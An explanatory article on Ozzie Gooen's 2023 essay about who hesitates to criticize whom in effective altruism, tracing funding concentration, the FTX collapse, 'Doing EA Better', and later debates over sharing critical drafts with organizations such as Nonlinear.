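# Ozzie Gooen's "Who is Uncomfortable Critiquing Who, Around EA?" and the debate over criticism in effective altruism and AI safety

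## Effective altruism, its funders and the complaints about criticism before February 2023

Ozzie Gooen posted the essay "Who is Uncomfortable Critiquing Who, Around EA?" in February 2023 on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main public discussion site. Gooen describes which groups in and around the movement are uncomfortable criticizing which others, and why. He runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which works on forecasting and evaluation, and he had already written about the subject in a post called "Select Challenges with Criticism and Evaluation Around EA".

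Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The philosophers Will MacAskill and Toby Ord were among its founders. It has its own charities, conferences, funders and forum, where readers vote posts and comments up or down to give each a score called karma. Some members work on global poverty or animal welfare. Others are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermist money goes largely to reducing the risks from pandemics and artificial intelligence. Many people in AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, therefore depend on the same donors as the rest of the movement.

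Those donors are few. Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest grant adviser, and most of the grants it recommends are funded by Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. In 2022 the movement could also draw on the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, who had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A forum post from late 2022, *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*, puts the two fortunes at a combined peak of close to $50 billion. Observers expected Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund to supply as much as 40% of the movement's longtermist grants that year, according to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022). He and other FTX employees also led a $580 million investment round in the AI company Anthropic. A researcher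 with doubts about how longtermists spent their money, or about the people it came from, therefore had very few places to apply if one of the big funders took offence.

### "Democratising Risk" and the "culture of fear"

People were complaining about this arrangement well before FTX failed. In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both research existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a collapse with no recovery), released *Democratising Risk*, a paper about their own field. They argued that the field's methods are not yet fit for purpose and may even increase the danger. They particularly criticized what they called the techno-utopian approach, which measures how bad a catastrophe is by the vast technological future that humanity would lose.

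Cremer described the difficulties the pair had faced over the paper in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. The paper was in its 28th version and had been reviewed by more than 20 people, about half of them chosen because the pair expected them to be sceptical. Many reviewers challenged its arguments and improved it. Others accused the pair of bad intentions, and some tried to stop publication, largely because they feared that it would offend key funders. Senior scholars told the pair in private that anyone who criticized the movement's central figures would be unable to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. "We don't know if these concerns are warranted", Cremer wrote.

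Grantmakers replied in the comments within days. MacAskill offered to find funding for critical work on longtermism. Another grantmaker promised not to hold such criticism against its authors or their institutions. A third wrote that whoever had warned the pair off did not speak for Open Philanthropy.

The fullest reply came from a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that promotes the movement, who was about to start a job at Open Philanthropy. He thought the scholars' fears were unwarranted. One author's institute had received a steady flow of Open Philanthropy grants, and he found it inconceivable that a single paper would end them. The other author's institute did not appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, so it had no grant to lose. He had spent three years at the Centre, had heard many private conversations among leaders, and had looked for a documented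 case of retaliation without finding one. He granted that he was more trusting than most people and might have missed things. He was also angry that reviewers had accused the pair of bad intentions, which he considered more serious than a hypothetical loss of funding.

Cremer partly agreed. She too had asked the senior scholars for evidence and found their arguments unconvincing, and her own dealings with people at Open Philanthropy suggested the opposite of what they feared. But she said that some people with influence over junior researchers' funding and posts believed Open Philanthropy would punish criticism, and acted on that belief. If she is right, criticism of a funder can decline even when the funder doesn't punish it, and searching for retaliatory grant decisions will not reveal the cause. Her account is hard to check because she and Kemp kept the names of those involved private.

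Another commenter thought the paper was poorly argued and raised a problem that neither side had an answer to. He wrote that funders should stop paying for consistently bad arguments, and that a criticism of the dominant view can be a bad argument like any other. But people who hold the dominant view have difficulty telling bad arguments from sound criticism of that view. A critic who loses a grant has a similar difficulty, because a rejection for poor quality looks much like a rejection out of annoyance.

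Two months later Evan Gaensbauer (2022), in *The Culture of Fear in Effective Altruism Is Much Worse than Commonly Recognized*, extended the complaint from one paper to the whole movement. He cited a conversation with a friend rather than incidents of his own. He had asked the friend, who like him had participated for a decade, to imagine telling someone at an EA organization that 60% of its work could not be done better and another 20% needed small changes, then expressing curiosity about the reasons for the rest. The friend thought you might get away with it, "but it would be hard".

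Most of those who replied said the description did not match their experience. One had seen organizations respond well to private criticism of their tactics, but expected more defensiveness about public criticism of particular people or values. Another had encountered apathy far more often than hostility and thought it no less damaging. A commenter called D0TheMath asked for survey data and urged Gaensbauer to write the articles he was holding back. D0TheMath offered to bet $10, at odds of 1:10, that five of them would each have zero or more karma a week after publication, unless the arguments were bad.

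The offer at least turned a general feeling into a prediction. But it would have tested whether forum readers downvote criticism, while the scholars around Cremer and Kemp had worried about grants. An author can still lose a job over an article that many strangers upvoted.

### The collapse of FTX

FTX failed in November 2022 and left customers, investors and lenders more than $11 billion short. A jury convicted its co-founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud in 2023, and he was sentenced to 25 years. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026 (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). By September 2022, the Future Fund had awarded $160 million, including $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism (Kahn, 2022, *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*). The fund's leaders resigned and warned that it would probably be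 unable to honor many of its commitments.

The collapse made the dispute about criticism more urgent and in some ways harder to conduct. One of the two large fortunes was gone, so longtermist projects depended more on the other. Open Philanthropy paused longtermist funding that month, after the collapse and a fall in Meta's share price, according to a summary on the reference site Longterm Wiki. People who had just lost a grant had more reason to stay on good terms with other potential funders.

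FTX's collapse also gave the movement its first example of the harm that might result when people keep doubts about a funder to themselves. According to Kahn, Moskovitz himself wrote that EA had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's conduct or provided a convenient rationalization for it. Cremer, who had wanted changes in how the movement governs itself, complained that MacAskill admitted only after FTX collapsed that he had been wrong to give such measures low priority. None of this proves that freer criticism would have exposed the fraud, which FTX's customers and professional investors also missed.

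The shock did not immediately make people speak more openly. In December 2022, an anonymous person told Oliver Habryka, who runs the team behind the discussion site LessWrong, that everyone was reluctant to say anything in public and that the downside risk was extremely high. Rob Bensinger later shared the conversation on the forum. The remark is one person's impression, but it dates from the weeks when candor about a funder would have been most useful. Several groups surveyed the movement's members afterward.

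### "Doing EA Better"

On 17 January 2023, about ten members of the movement, most of whom worked on existential risk, posted *Doing EA Better*, a critique of more than 20,000 words, under the shared pseudonym ConcernedEAs. They had written most of it before FTX fell. The part relevant to Gooen's subject starts with a distinction between two kinds of criticism.

"Shallow" critiques use the movement's own vocabulary to adjust something everyone already accepts, such as by proposing to rate some charitable program 12% higher. "Deep" critiques suggest that a fundamental way of doing things is wrong, take on a prominent person, or come from a different politics, often in a style that marks the writer as an outsider. ConcernedEAs thought the movement was admirably open to shallow critiques and remarkably resistant to deep ones. This would explain the disagreement under Gaensbauer's post, where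 one member found criticism welcome everywhere and another found it dangerous.

ConcernedEAs wrote that, in their experience, concerns about funding had done the most to keep people from publishing deep critiques. They argued that work on existential risk is hard to fund from outside the movement, and that inside it Open Philanthropy, along with FTX until its fall, had an "almost hegemonic" role. Because grantmakers know one another well, an applicant who admits to heretical views must expect word to spread and may lose every funder at once. It is therefore rational, they argued, to put a critical project aside, however important it seems. ConcernedEAs believed that the funders who had promised to tolerate dissent meant it, but found the promise hard to rely on given which projects won grants, how similar the grantmakers' backgrounds were, and what had happened to Cremer and Kemp.

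The record of grants is weaker evidence than they claimed, because it doesn't show why deep critiques are missing. Funders may have refused them, judged them poor, or never received any because their authors had already given up. The last explanation would confirm that people are afraid, but not that their fear is justified.

As an example, ConcernedEAs cited an entry in a 2022 contest for criticism of the movement. "The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest" warned of the political and ethical risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. Its author used a pseudonym for fear of damage to their career, and the entry won nothing. A commenter who gave further reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried was heavily downvoted and eventually deleted the comment. This looked very bad after November 2022, but the evidence is mixed. The author was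 plainly afraid and the warning was good, but the judges may have just preferred other entries, and nobody is known to have punished the author.

One researcher objected that people had rewarded him for co-writing an argument that most of the movement's money had been spent far from optimally. ConcernedEAs replied that a well-known researcher with mostly orthodox views gets a kinder hearing, and that there are naturally few examples of criticism that fear has kept out of print. They offered their own post as one. The reply is reasonable, but it makes their claim very hard to refute. The researcher answered that it is somewhat self-fulfilling to publish under a pseudonym and then cite pseudonyms as proof that critics need them.

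ConcernedEAs wanted structural changes. In *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, an extract they posted separately in February 2023, they asked funders to pay for deep critiques and proposed a foundation with its own money to investigate EA institutions. They reported in *Preamble to the Preamble*, another part of the series, that very high-profile members had written to them to discuss concrete steps. They still intended to stay anonymous until somebody showed, at some personal sacrifice, that a deep critique would not harm a career.

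### RobertM's case for speaking anyway

A few days before "Doing EA Better" appeared, RobertM (2023), a member of the LessWrong team, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same fears in *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles*. He wrote that since moving to Berkeley half a year earlier, he had kept hearing that people held back criticism to avoid annoying an important funder, and that this surprised him every time. He numbered the eight possible outcomes of three yes-or-no questions: whether you publish the criticism, whether it is accurate, and whether the funder then pays for your work.

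| | Funder funds you | Funder does not fund you |
|---|---|---|
| You publish, and the criticism is accurate | 1 | 2 |
| You publish, and the criticism is inaccurate | 3 | 4 |
| You stay silent, and the criticism is accurate | 5 | 6 |
| You stay silent, and the criticism is inaccurate | 7 | 8 |

The fear attaches to outcomes 2 and 4. RobertM did not call them impossible. He thought that people overestimate how likely they are and how much they would cost, and underestimate what silence does to community epistemics, meaning how well the community as a whole forms true beliefs. The table helps to show what he needs for this. Outcomes 6 and 8 are there because silent people fail to get grants too, so the price of speaking is only the difference that it makes to one's chances. If an applicant has a 40% chance of a grant when silent and 35% after publishing, the criticism has cost five percentage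 points, even though the likeliest result is a refusal that will feel like punishment. (The figures are invented; RobertM gave none, and his post rests on personal experience.)

But his conclusion does not depend on the consequences being mild. Even "assuming the worst, you should pay those costs", he wrote, because nobody does better in the long run by faking beliefs to get money from intolerant funders. If a funder drops someone over accurate criticism, other people can respond only if they have seen both the criticism and the missing grant. He expected a few such cases to be enough to show a pattern, since obviously good projects tend to attract several funders and a lone refusal would stand out. This is the weakest step in his argument when applied to January 2023, because longtermist projects had just lost one of their two largest funders. Where only one big funder is left, there is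 little to compare its refusals with.

Inaccurate criticism may give a funder a fair reason to withhold funding if it reveals seriously bad judgment. RobertM supposed that most honest people who worry about this have imposter syndrome. He also wanted the community to support people who are harmed for making careful criticisms, perhaps by awarding them prizes afterward. He disagreed with the movement on one point himself, saying that its career fairs should not invite companies that build more powerful AI hardware.

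One commenter used to attribute other people's fears of voicing criticism to social anxiety and considered them fairly irrational. Then, in 2022, an openly longtermist organization immediately rejected the commenter's job application, explaining that the applicant was not convinced of longtermism. The commenter had explained those doubts in an essay that effective altruism's introductory handbook now features as its critical piece on longtermism.

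An organization that exists to promote longtermism can fairly want staff who believe in it, and the commenter bore the organization no grudge. It rejected the commenter for holding a view rather than for airing it. But that distinction matters little to someone deciding whether to publish such an essay, because they would lose the job either way and publishing makes the view easier to find. The commenter still thought keeping quiet was harmful, but now saw speaking up as riskier, especially for people who live on EA grants or salaries.

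RobertM recognized that his own position was easy. He had come to this work mid-career, after years as a software engineer in industry. If he angered everyone who hired or funded in the fields he cared about, he would return, under no time pressure, to an ordinary engineering job near family and friends in Los Angeles. He acknowledged that many others were not in this position. "Doing EA Better" was written mostly by people who had precarious, grant-dependent jobs or were living on savings while they applied for their next grant.

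## What Gooen's post says: who hesitates to criticize whom, and why

Gooen posted "Who is Uncomfortable Critiquing Who, Around EA?" on 24 February 2023, five weeks after "Doing EA Better" appeared. In that earlier post, ConcernedEAs had written mostly about the fear of losing a grant. Gooen thought that, to a first approximation, everyone is slightly afraid of everyone else. Researchers are nervous about criticizing funders, but funders also avoid criticizing the people they fund, colleagues go easy on each other, and members of the movement often don't answer its critics. He blamed the situation more than any particular group.

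The post covers only discomfort, Gooen's word for whatever makes a person reluctant to voice a criticism, from awkwardness to fear of losing a job. A criticism can also fail at other stages before it changes a decision. For instance, critics often misjudge how decision makers think and waste their time writing to them. An early reviewer told Gooen that discomfort wasn't a problem. Gooen did not try to persuade the reviewer otherwise. He wanted to explore what the problem looks like and left open how severe it is. He relied on anecdotes, introspection, management books and the many complaints he had heard from people in the movement. He has no counts to support his claims that particular groups are uncomfortable.

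Gooen uses an anecdote to explain why he distrusts official invitations to criticize. He had been around several group houses that had a written policy of asking victims of sexual abuse to speak up. Few did, and many of the houses assumed that all was well. Gooen later learned of serious incidents. The victims had not trusted the people who ran the houses, and the policy didn't change that. Similarly, a funder that invites criticism and receives little can't tell from the silence whether its grantees are content or afraid.

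### The earlier post on criticism

Gooen had already argued on 10 February, in "Select Challenges with Criticism and Evaluation Around EA", that people who sense that someone dislikes them, without knowing why, tend to assume the worst. He had heard rejected applicants conclude that they were hopeless researchers, that they went to the wrong parties, or that funders were punishing them for criticism. Keeping quiet to spare someone's feelings can therefore hurt them more than an explanation would.

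He also thought that people need a long time to learn how to criticize another community. Someone who wants EAs to listen has to learn which risks to watch for and how EAs actually behave, which may differ from their stated rules. The critic should also be comfortable with the movement's philosophical assumptions, use its vocabulary, and seem credible and well-meaning. EAs face the same requirements when they criticize another community. Few people make this effort, so communities with different norms usually misunderstand each other.

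Writing tactful criticism takes work, even for insiders. When Nuño Sempere reviewed Open Philanthropy's spending on criminal justice reform, the draft went through several rounds of revision, mostly to balance being polite with being informative. Gooen was sure the piece would have been far less productive without those revisions. A critic writing in spare evenings may not have time for them.

The earlier post also criticizes muddled vocabulary. People who do "evaluation" ignore useful books because the books call the subject "feedback", and Gooen admitted to using "uncomfortable", "inconvenient" and "scary" more or less interchangeably. The later post has the same problem, using "discomfort" for both a manager's embarrassment and a researcher's fear of losing their income. The distinction matters because training might cure the embarrassment, but the researcher needs a second funder.

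### Who hesitates, and why

| Who might criticize | Whom | Why they hesitate, according to Gooen |
|---|---|---|
| Charity evaluators | Global health charities | They hesitate little over the best charities. Criticizing mediocre ones would cause bad feeling and interest few donors. |
| Evaluators | Longtermist organizations | They know the people socially and fear their resentment. |
| Community members | Funders and leaders | There are few funders, and their opinions are similar. Upsetting one can feel like a lifetime ban. |
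| Funders and leaders | The people they fund or lead | It looks like punching down, and they lack time to deal with the replies. |
| EAs | Outside groups | They fear attacks online and want to keep up a polite image. |
| Outsiders | EA | A large, powerful movement is intimidating, and outsiders gain little by explaining their objections to it. |
| EAs | EA's critics | It looks like punching down, readers expect bias, and a reply may give trolls attention. |

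Global health comes closest to what Gooen wants. When GiveWell began evaluating charities, its staff were not friends with the charities' leaders. But GiveWell concentrates on the most effective charities, and a charity is more willing to cooperate with an evaluator who already thinks well of it. Gooen knew of little systematic research by EAs on mediocre or poor charities. Donors looking for the best charity have no use for such research, and he suspected that people also avoided it because it would probably cause animosity.

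Longtermist evaluators go to the same conferences as the people they might evaluate, and so does Gooen. He admired the yearly reviews by a forum member called Larks, but they mostly highlighted good work. He credits AI safety researchers with arguing candidly about strategies and research directions. He thinks it is a separate matter to say publicly that an AI company such as OpenAI or DeepMind is doing net harm, because in that case people worry mainly about a public backlash. He also concedes that discomfort is only one reason for the shortage of evaluations. Evaluations are expensive, and there are arguably so few longtermist organizations that a donor who read a bad review would have no alternative to fund.

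The funders make Gooen nervous even though he has done some funding work, knows many of them personally and respects most of them. He thought the movement might have only a few like-minded funders for another 20 to 50 years. That would be most of a career, which helps explain why someone who doesn't know the funders well might imagine a lifetime ban.

Funders rarely criticize an organization in public. They just don't fund it, and the applicant learns almost nothing from that. Gooen mentions one exception, the Long-Term Future Fund, which publishes write-ups of the projects it funds, but rejected applicants still get no public explanation. He compares the situation with Google, where employees publicly criticize management far more than management criticizes them.

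The remaining pairs involve people outside the movement. Gooen avoids criticizing many groups online, particularly on Twitter, because he fears aggressive replies. He thinks EAs, himself included, have dismissed other groups without making clear why. A critic can be both polite and honest by adding enough nuance and repeated signs of respect, but the result is so long and dry that almost nobody will read it. He doesn't claim to have a solution.

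### What speaking costs the critic

Gooen illustrates the incentives with an ordinary company. An employee has little to gain from criticizing management and may have a lot to lose. Gooen asks whether honesty is worth a roughly 3% chance of resentment, even if the managers seem really nice. A manager can hide the resentment and act on it later, so the employee may never find out about it.

Suppose that a grantee faces the same 3% risk, and that a resentful funder would withhold $100,000 of future funding. Speaking then costs the grantee 0.03 × $100,000 = $3,000 in expectation. Suppose also that the criticism would save other people in the movement $50,000 by stopping a bad project. The movement as a whole would be far better off if the grantee spoke. But if only 1% of the benefit comes back to the grantee, they gain $500 and lose $3,000. They would need to receive 6% just to break even. (The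 dollar figures are illustrative. The 3% is Gooen's, but he offered it as a rough guess about companies and gave no estimate for funders.)

Many effective altruists would gladly give up $3,000 to save others $50,000, but they may keep quiet if they doubt that anybody will listen. If the criticism has only a 5% chance of changing the decision, its expected benefit falls to $2,500, and even a grantee who values others' money as much as their own has reason not to speak up. A small risk of resentment can therefore silence people when the other stages between criticism and decision work badly. The risk also accumulates, so someone who makes ten criticisms, each with an independent 3% chance of causing resentment, has about a 26% chance of causing it at least once.

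Gooen thinks these incentives generally keep the people who could give the best criticism quiet. Those who know how a funder works have often learned it by working with the funder or living on its grants, so they have more to lose. The loudest critics tend to have less at stake and, on average, less inside knowledge. He noticed that recent posts attacking "EA Leadership" came mostly from anonymous accounts or from people who were new to the movement or on its edges. Leaders who judge their critics by public criticism may then decide that the critics don't understand the job.

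This is plausible, but well-informed people might also stay quiet because they have fewer complaints. Gooen's own experience partly supports that explanation. He estimated that he had spent 30 hours explaining the position of senior leaders to angry members of the movement, many of whom had a very poor idea of how the leadership worked. Probably both things happen, but public posts can't show how common each is, because the people who stay quiet don't write them.

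Leaders also find it hard to argue in public. They are outnumbered and short of time, and readers are less forgiving when someone powerful criticizes someone less powerful than the other way around. Many therefore leave bad criticism unanswered, but they can still act privately by turning down a grant or advising against a hire. Gooen calls this combination "catastrophic for trust building". If a researcher publishes a criticism, hears nothing from the funder and later receives a rejection without reasons, the researcher and any colleagues who hear about it will come up with their own explanation, and the simplest is revenge.

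Leaders also have to trust the community. They share information to the extent that they trust people not to use it against them, and Gooen thinks a Twitter mob is a real danger for someone in a public position. If a funder explains a rejection and the applicant posts the explanation with angry comments, the funder will probably send the next applicant a form letter.

### Three objections

Gooen expected readers to object that EA was already getting plenty of criticism. He agreed that some groups had become too comfortable attacking it, especially since the collapse of FTX. But even if many loud critics are wrong, the movement may be wrong too, and the people with the most informative criticisms may not have spoken. Several smart acquaintances had given him arguments he hadn't heard before against parts of EA thinking, but still seemed reluctant to post them. Bad criticism makes this problem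 worse by tiring readers, so he wanted the movement to get faster at picking out the few pieces that deserve attention.

One of his examples is weak. He had the impression that a recent *Time* article about sexual harassment and abuse in the movement came out largely because attacks on EA were expected to get page views, but he offered no evidence. His own story of the group houses shows why people might take such complaints to an outsider.

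Other readers might say that they feel free to criticize EA. Gooen mostly feels welcome to do so too, but he has spent a lot of time learning how. To find out how comfortable others are, he would ask people on the periphery, with the most to lose or the least to gain. A confident insider's experience is poor evidence of how those people feel.

The third objection is that a movement benefits when people are scared to attack it. Gooen partly agrees and says online bullying probably works to some extent, but he doesn't want to live in an intellectual environment that relies on it. He also finds it very hard to tell which criticisms will be harmful and which useful, and whatever scares off the bad critics may scare off the good ones. His point about who has most to lose makes this answer stronger than he seems to notice. People are easier to scare when they have more at stake, so if the best-informed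 critics have the most at stake, intimidation would silence them before it silenced people who rant and have no grants to lose.

### The remedies

Gooen suggests that management consultants are probably the quickest help, because businesses have the same troubles all the time. Two weeks earlier he had been less hopeful, guessing that 20 experts on troubled communities would give 20 different points of view and warning that bad advice in this area is plentiful. A consultant could be useful inside an organization, where a chief executive can change how managers ask for feedback. It is harder to see what one could do for an independent researcher who is afraid of a funder, since the two share no boss. Gooen expected such experts to help with only some of the movement's internal problems.

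Gooen's best proposal is to survey people about which groups they are comfortable criticizing. Leaders who ask themselves whether they feel open to feedback will nearly always say yes, so he would ask the people who might give it. He also suggested using cluster analysis, which sorts people by how similar their answers are, to find out which groups matter. He predicted that many of the groups he discussed would report discomforts somewhat like those he described.

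Gooen himself ran a few preliminary Twitter polls, which he called incredibly hasty and obviously very biased. His own followers were the main audience, and they probably included too many people who already share his interests and too few of the outsiders he most wanted to hear from. The polls therefore can't settle whether his prediction is right.

Later surveys have covered related topics but haven't directly measured who is uncomfortable criticizing whom. *Updates on community health survey results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports on 398 people who answered a survey by the research organization Rethink Priorities between December 2023 and January 2024. Most respondents trusted Open Philanthropy, and of those who gave reasons for dissatisfaction with the movement, 20% named its leadership as a very important one. But a grantee can trust a funder's judgment and still be afraid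 to criticize the funder. Anyone who tries Gooen's idea would also find that the results depend partly on where respondents are recruited. In this survey, people who came through an email list were more satisfied than those who came from elsewhere, mainly the forum. People who have left the movement are the hardest to reach.

Two smaller efforts asked about reluctance directly. *This is why people are reluctant to write on the EA Forum* (2024) collected 20 responses in four days. One respondent blamed groupthink on the way karma gives popular writers more voting power. Vasco Grilo (2024), in *How much pressure do you feel against externally expressing views…*, asked people whether they felt pressure not to contradict their manager or organization in public. Twelve answered, and five reported extreme pressure. But three of those five worked outside the movement, as a British civil servant,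 a lawyer and a call-center operator. The three people who named an employer within it, including Grilo, reported mild pressure or none. That may mean that EA organizations are unusually tolerant, or that people under real pressure didn't name their employer, but twelve volunteers are too few to tell.

A proper version of Gooen's survey would be much larger. Seven groups make 42 pairs of critic and target, since funders criticizing grantees is a different case from grantees criticizing funders. Some groups are so small that if five grantmakers answer, for example, their colleagues may recognize them. To learn whether the fear is justified, someone would also have to examine what happened to people who did criticize others.

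Gooen would also use intermediaries, who collect criticism in private and pass on a summary. Companies do this for executives in 360-degree reviews, which gather opinions from the people above, below and beside them. As a board member, he regularly tries to find out what staff are unwilling to tell an executive director, and he has succeeded several times. Intermediaries can protect critics before the culture changes. They work less well when only two or three people could know about the problem, because even a summary will identify them. Critics also have to trust the intermediary, and the victims in the group houses did not trust the management. In December 2025 Gooen announced RoastMyPost, a tool that uses language models to evaluate blog posts. The tool doesn't risk losing a grant when it criticizes a funder, but it can only assess what somebody has dared to write down, not what grantees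 say about a funder in private.

Gooen's long-term idea is to grade communities on "epistemic safety". Restaurants in some cities display a letter grade for hygiene, and he wonders whether communities could earn one for how well they take criticism, and then compete to improve. The evidence that restaurant grades improve health is disputed. An influential 2003 study by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospitalizations for foodborne illness fell by 20% after Los Angeles introduced grades in 1998. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) improved the data and methods and found that the result did not hold up. Jin and Leslie (2019) defended it in a reply, but acknowledged that the fall was insignificant when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California.

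A hygiene inspector can measure a refrigerator's temperature, but an inspector of communities would have to judge whether people had kept quiet out of fear. A community that wanted a good grade could hold a criticism contest, thank everyone who took part and change nothing. A grade based on anonymous surveys would be harder to fake, though members who are proud of their community might still answer too favorably. Gooen only wonders about such grades, and they would depend on the surveys he wants first.

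## Replies to the post and the dispute over criticism norms

David Thorstad, a philosopher who criticized effective altruism on his blog *Ineffective Altruism*, commented on Gooen's post that effective altruists continually surprised him with how receptive they were. He said they regularly invited him to speak at conferences because of the blog. Many of his readers, perhaps most, were effective altruists, who often read his criticisms from start to finish and were a bit put off by his lighter posts. He had found more openness among them than in many other communities he belonged to, including highly educated ones.

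Thorstad's experience counts against the complaint in "Doing EA Better" that the movement welcomes only shallow criticism. But he argues in the dense style that EA readers like, and ConcernedEAs had said that deep critiques often come in an outsider's style. He also said that he had been frightened at times, had to change how he spoke to be heard, and might still face some sanction. He didn't want to speak for critics in other positions.

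Another commenter had often heard people claim, like Gooen's early reviewer, that everyone feels free to criticize. He thought they were generalizing from the people around them. In his view, a leader who controls funding works mostly with people who agree with them, and those colleagues may feel safe enough to push back on details. People with more important disagreements may say nothing, so the leader concludes that criticism is welcome and that everyone agrees.

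He also suggested why longtermist work gets less criticism than global health work. Critics of a health program can discuss the evidence, but critics of a longtermist project often have to judge the people running it and their ideas. He spoke to many people who didn't find longtermism particularly plausible but had decided, rationally in his view, that it wasn't smart to say so. Although he was a 6-foot-5 man with a philosophy PhD and had criticized other parts of EA quite a bit, he still found doing so stressful.

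### How much silence tells a leader

Such a leader can be far wrong. Suppose, for example, that a project has a 50% chance of being seriously flawed, that ten people know enough to tell, and that none of them would object to a sound project. If each has a 30% chance of speaking up about a flaw, the chance that all ten stay silent about a flawed project is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028. After hearing nothing, the leader should put the chance of a flaw at 0.028 / (0.028 + 1), or about 3%.

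Now suppose that the ten are nervous, and each would speak up with probability 0.03. They would all stay silent about a flawed project with probability 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74, so the chance of a flaw given their silence is still 0.74 / (0.74 + 1), or about 42%. The leader hears the same silence in both cases, so a leader who mistakes nervous staff for relaxed ones will be almost certain that a project is fine when the odds are close to even.

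The calculation assumes that the ten people decide independently. That is doubtful if they all depend on the same funder, and a fear that they share makes their silence less informative. Suppose the leader thinks it equally likely that all ten are relaxed (0.3) or that all ten are nervous (0.03). Silence then leaves a 28% chance of a flaw. Ten independent people with the same average willingness to speak, 0.165, would have brought it down to 14%. (All these probabilities are invented. Nobody has measured the real ones.)

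### Two other explanations

A third commenter thought Gooen had picked the wrong problem, at least for AI safety. In this commenter's view, people in the field do voice criticism, but AI safety researchers ignore or discourage it because they think dangerous AI will arrive soon. The commenter cited two critical posts by a well-qualified machine learning researcher on deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals during training. The commenter counted one or two thoughtful replies at best, on a site where, by the commenter's estimate, thousands of people were predicting doom. People in global health, by contrast, seek out external audits.

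Gooen agreed that there were other bottlenecks, said he had meant to write about only one, and added a paragraph to the post to make that clear. A low reply count is weak evidence, since readers also skip posts they find unconvincing or too technical. But if the commenter is right, Gooen's surveys and intermediaries would do little for AI safety, because they help people voice criticism, which this author had already done.

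Commenters also debated Gooen's remark that Google's employees criticize management in public far more than the reverse. One thought awkwardness explained little of this difference, because managers can get what they want from employees by using their authority, up to firing them, and would gain nothing from public criticism. Someone replied that middle managers often have gripes about their teams and can't easily fire people. The first commenter answered that even those managers would gain nothing by complaining publicly. Another participant raised the case of a former employee who posts false and unkind things about the company, arguing that since nobody can fire that person, managers would have an obvious reason to reply publicly if they didn't find it uncomfortable.

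The commenter's explanation fits funders well. A funder that doubts a project can decline to fund it, and gains little by publishing its reasons. If that is why funders stay silent, Gooen can't infer from their silence that they are uncomfortable. Other donors still don't learn those reasons, and funders would need an incentive to publish them, which more courage wouldn't provide.

### Showing criticism to its target first

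In March 2023, Jeff Kaufman (2023) proposed in *Run Posts By Orgs* that anyone about to publish criticism of an EA organization should generally send the organization a draft and wait about a week. He argued that an organization that gets no warning must either drop other work to answer in a hurry or answer late, when most people who read the criticism won't see the reply. He added that outsiders commonly lack important details. Critics would not have to make changes or accept repeated delays. He cited as a model a critique of the Happier Lives Institute, a charity research group. The critic had shared it in advance, so readers got a detailed response the same day.

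Kaufman expected the movement to lose a few good posts because of the practice, since some people, himself included, find it much easier to write when they can publish immediately. He wrote this post in one sitting. He thought the better replies were worth that loss.

*Run Posts By Orgs* was much more popular on the EA Forum, where it had 171 karma at one point, than on LessWrong, where it had 19. On LessWrong, a member of Lightcone, the organization that runs the site, objected that critics are often afraid of retaliation and also afraid to say so, and that many would rather drop the subject than write privately to the people they fear. Kaufman added an exception for critics who expect retaliation or have had a bad experience with the organization. The Lightcone member thought the problem went beyond these cases, because even a critic of ordinary work may not know how the organization will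 react.

Sarah Levin argued on the EA Forum that critics owe an organization no notice until it has shown that it responds cooperatively. Levin would write to GiveWell before publishing a criticism, because it had answered past critics with detailed technical discussion and cash prizes. Levin would not write to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which Levin accused of breaking a confidentiality request to prepare its public answer to an upcoming critique. Newcomers can't be expected to know such histories. Levin thought that Kaufman himself would often be right to share drafts, since he knew many of the movement's key figures and his marriage to Julia Wise, an influential community leader, protected him from most retaliation.

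Much of this depends on how organizations usually respond to drafts. Before publishing a post that mentioned many organizations, Elizabeth, a forum writer who had been wary of sharing drafts, emailed 12 addresses, sent one Facebook message and made one open call for information. Ten of these 14 attempts had produced a reply by the start of the next day. Three organizations, 80,000 Hours, Anima International and GiveDirectly, had not answered when she published a week later. The replies led her to remove two examples and clarify two others, and she found the process easier than expected. But nobody she contacted had more than a few paragraphs to check, and some of the mentions were positive, so her results don't show how an organization would respond to a long post accusing it of mistreating people.

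That case arose in September 2023, when Ben Pace of Lightcone was about to publish people's accounts of bad experiences working with Nonlinear, an organization that supported AI safety projects. Nonlinear said that parts of the draft were false and libelous, asked for another week to gather evidence and threatened to sue, but Pace published anyway.

Habryka, who runs Lightcone, defended the decision. He believed that Pace's sources faced a substantial threat of retaliation and would be safer once the conflict was public, because they could then ask for help. He estimated that a week's delay would take up about 40 hours of productive time, since people in such a dispute can hardly concentrate on anything else. He argued that each request to wait or check again sounds reasonable by itself, but that together these requests stop most people from publishing. He also distrusted private conversations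 with the accused. He remembered hearing of people who had meant to warn others about Bankman-Fried, then talked to him and came away reassured, though Bankman-Fried had never really answered their concerns.

Habryka was an interested party, since Nonlinear had threatened his organization too. But he also provided a named example of someone withholding information, which Gooen's argument had lacked. He said he had been intimidated into not sharing his concerns about FTX more widely, and considered this one of the worst mistakes of his career.

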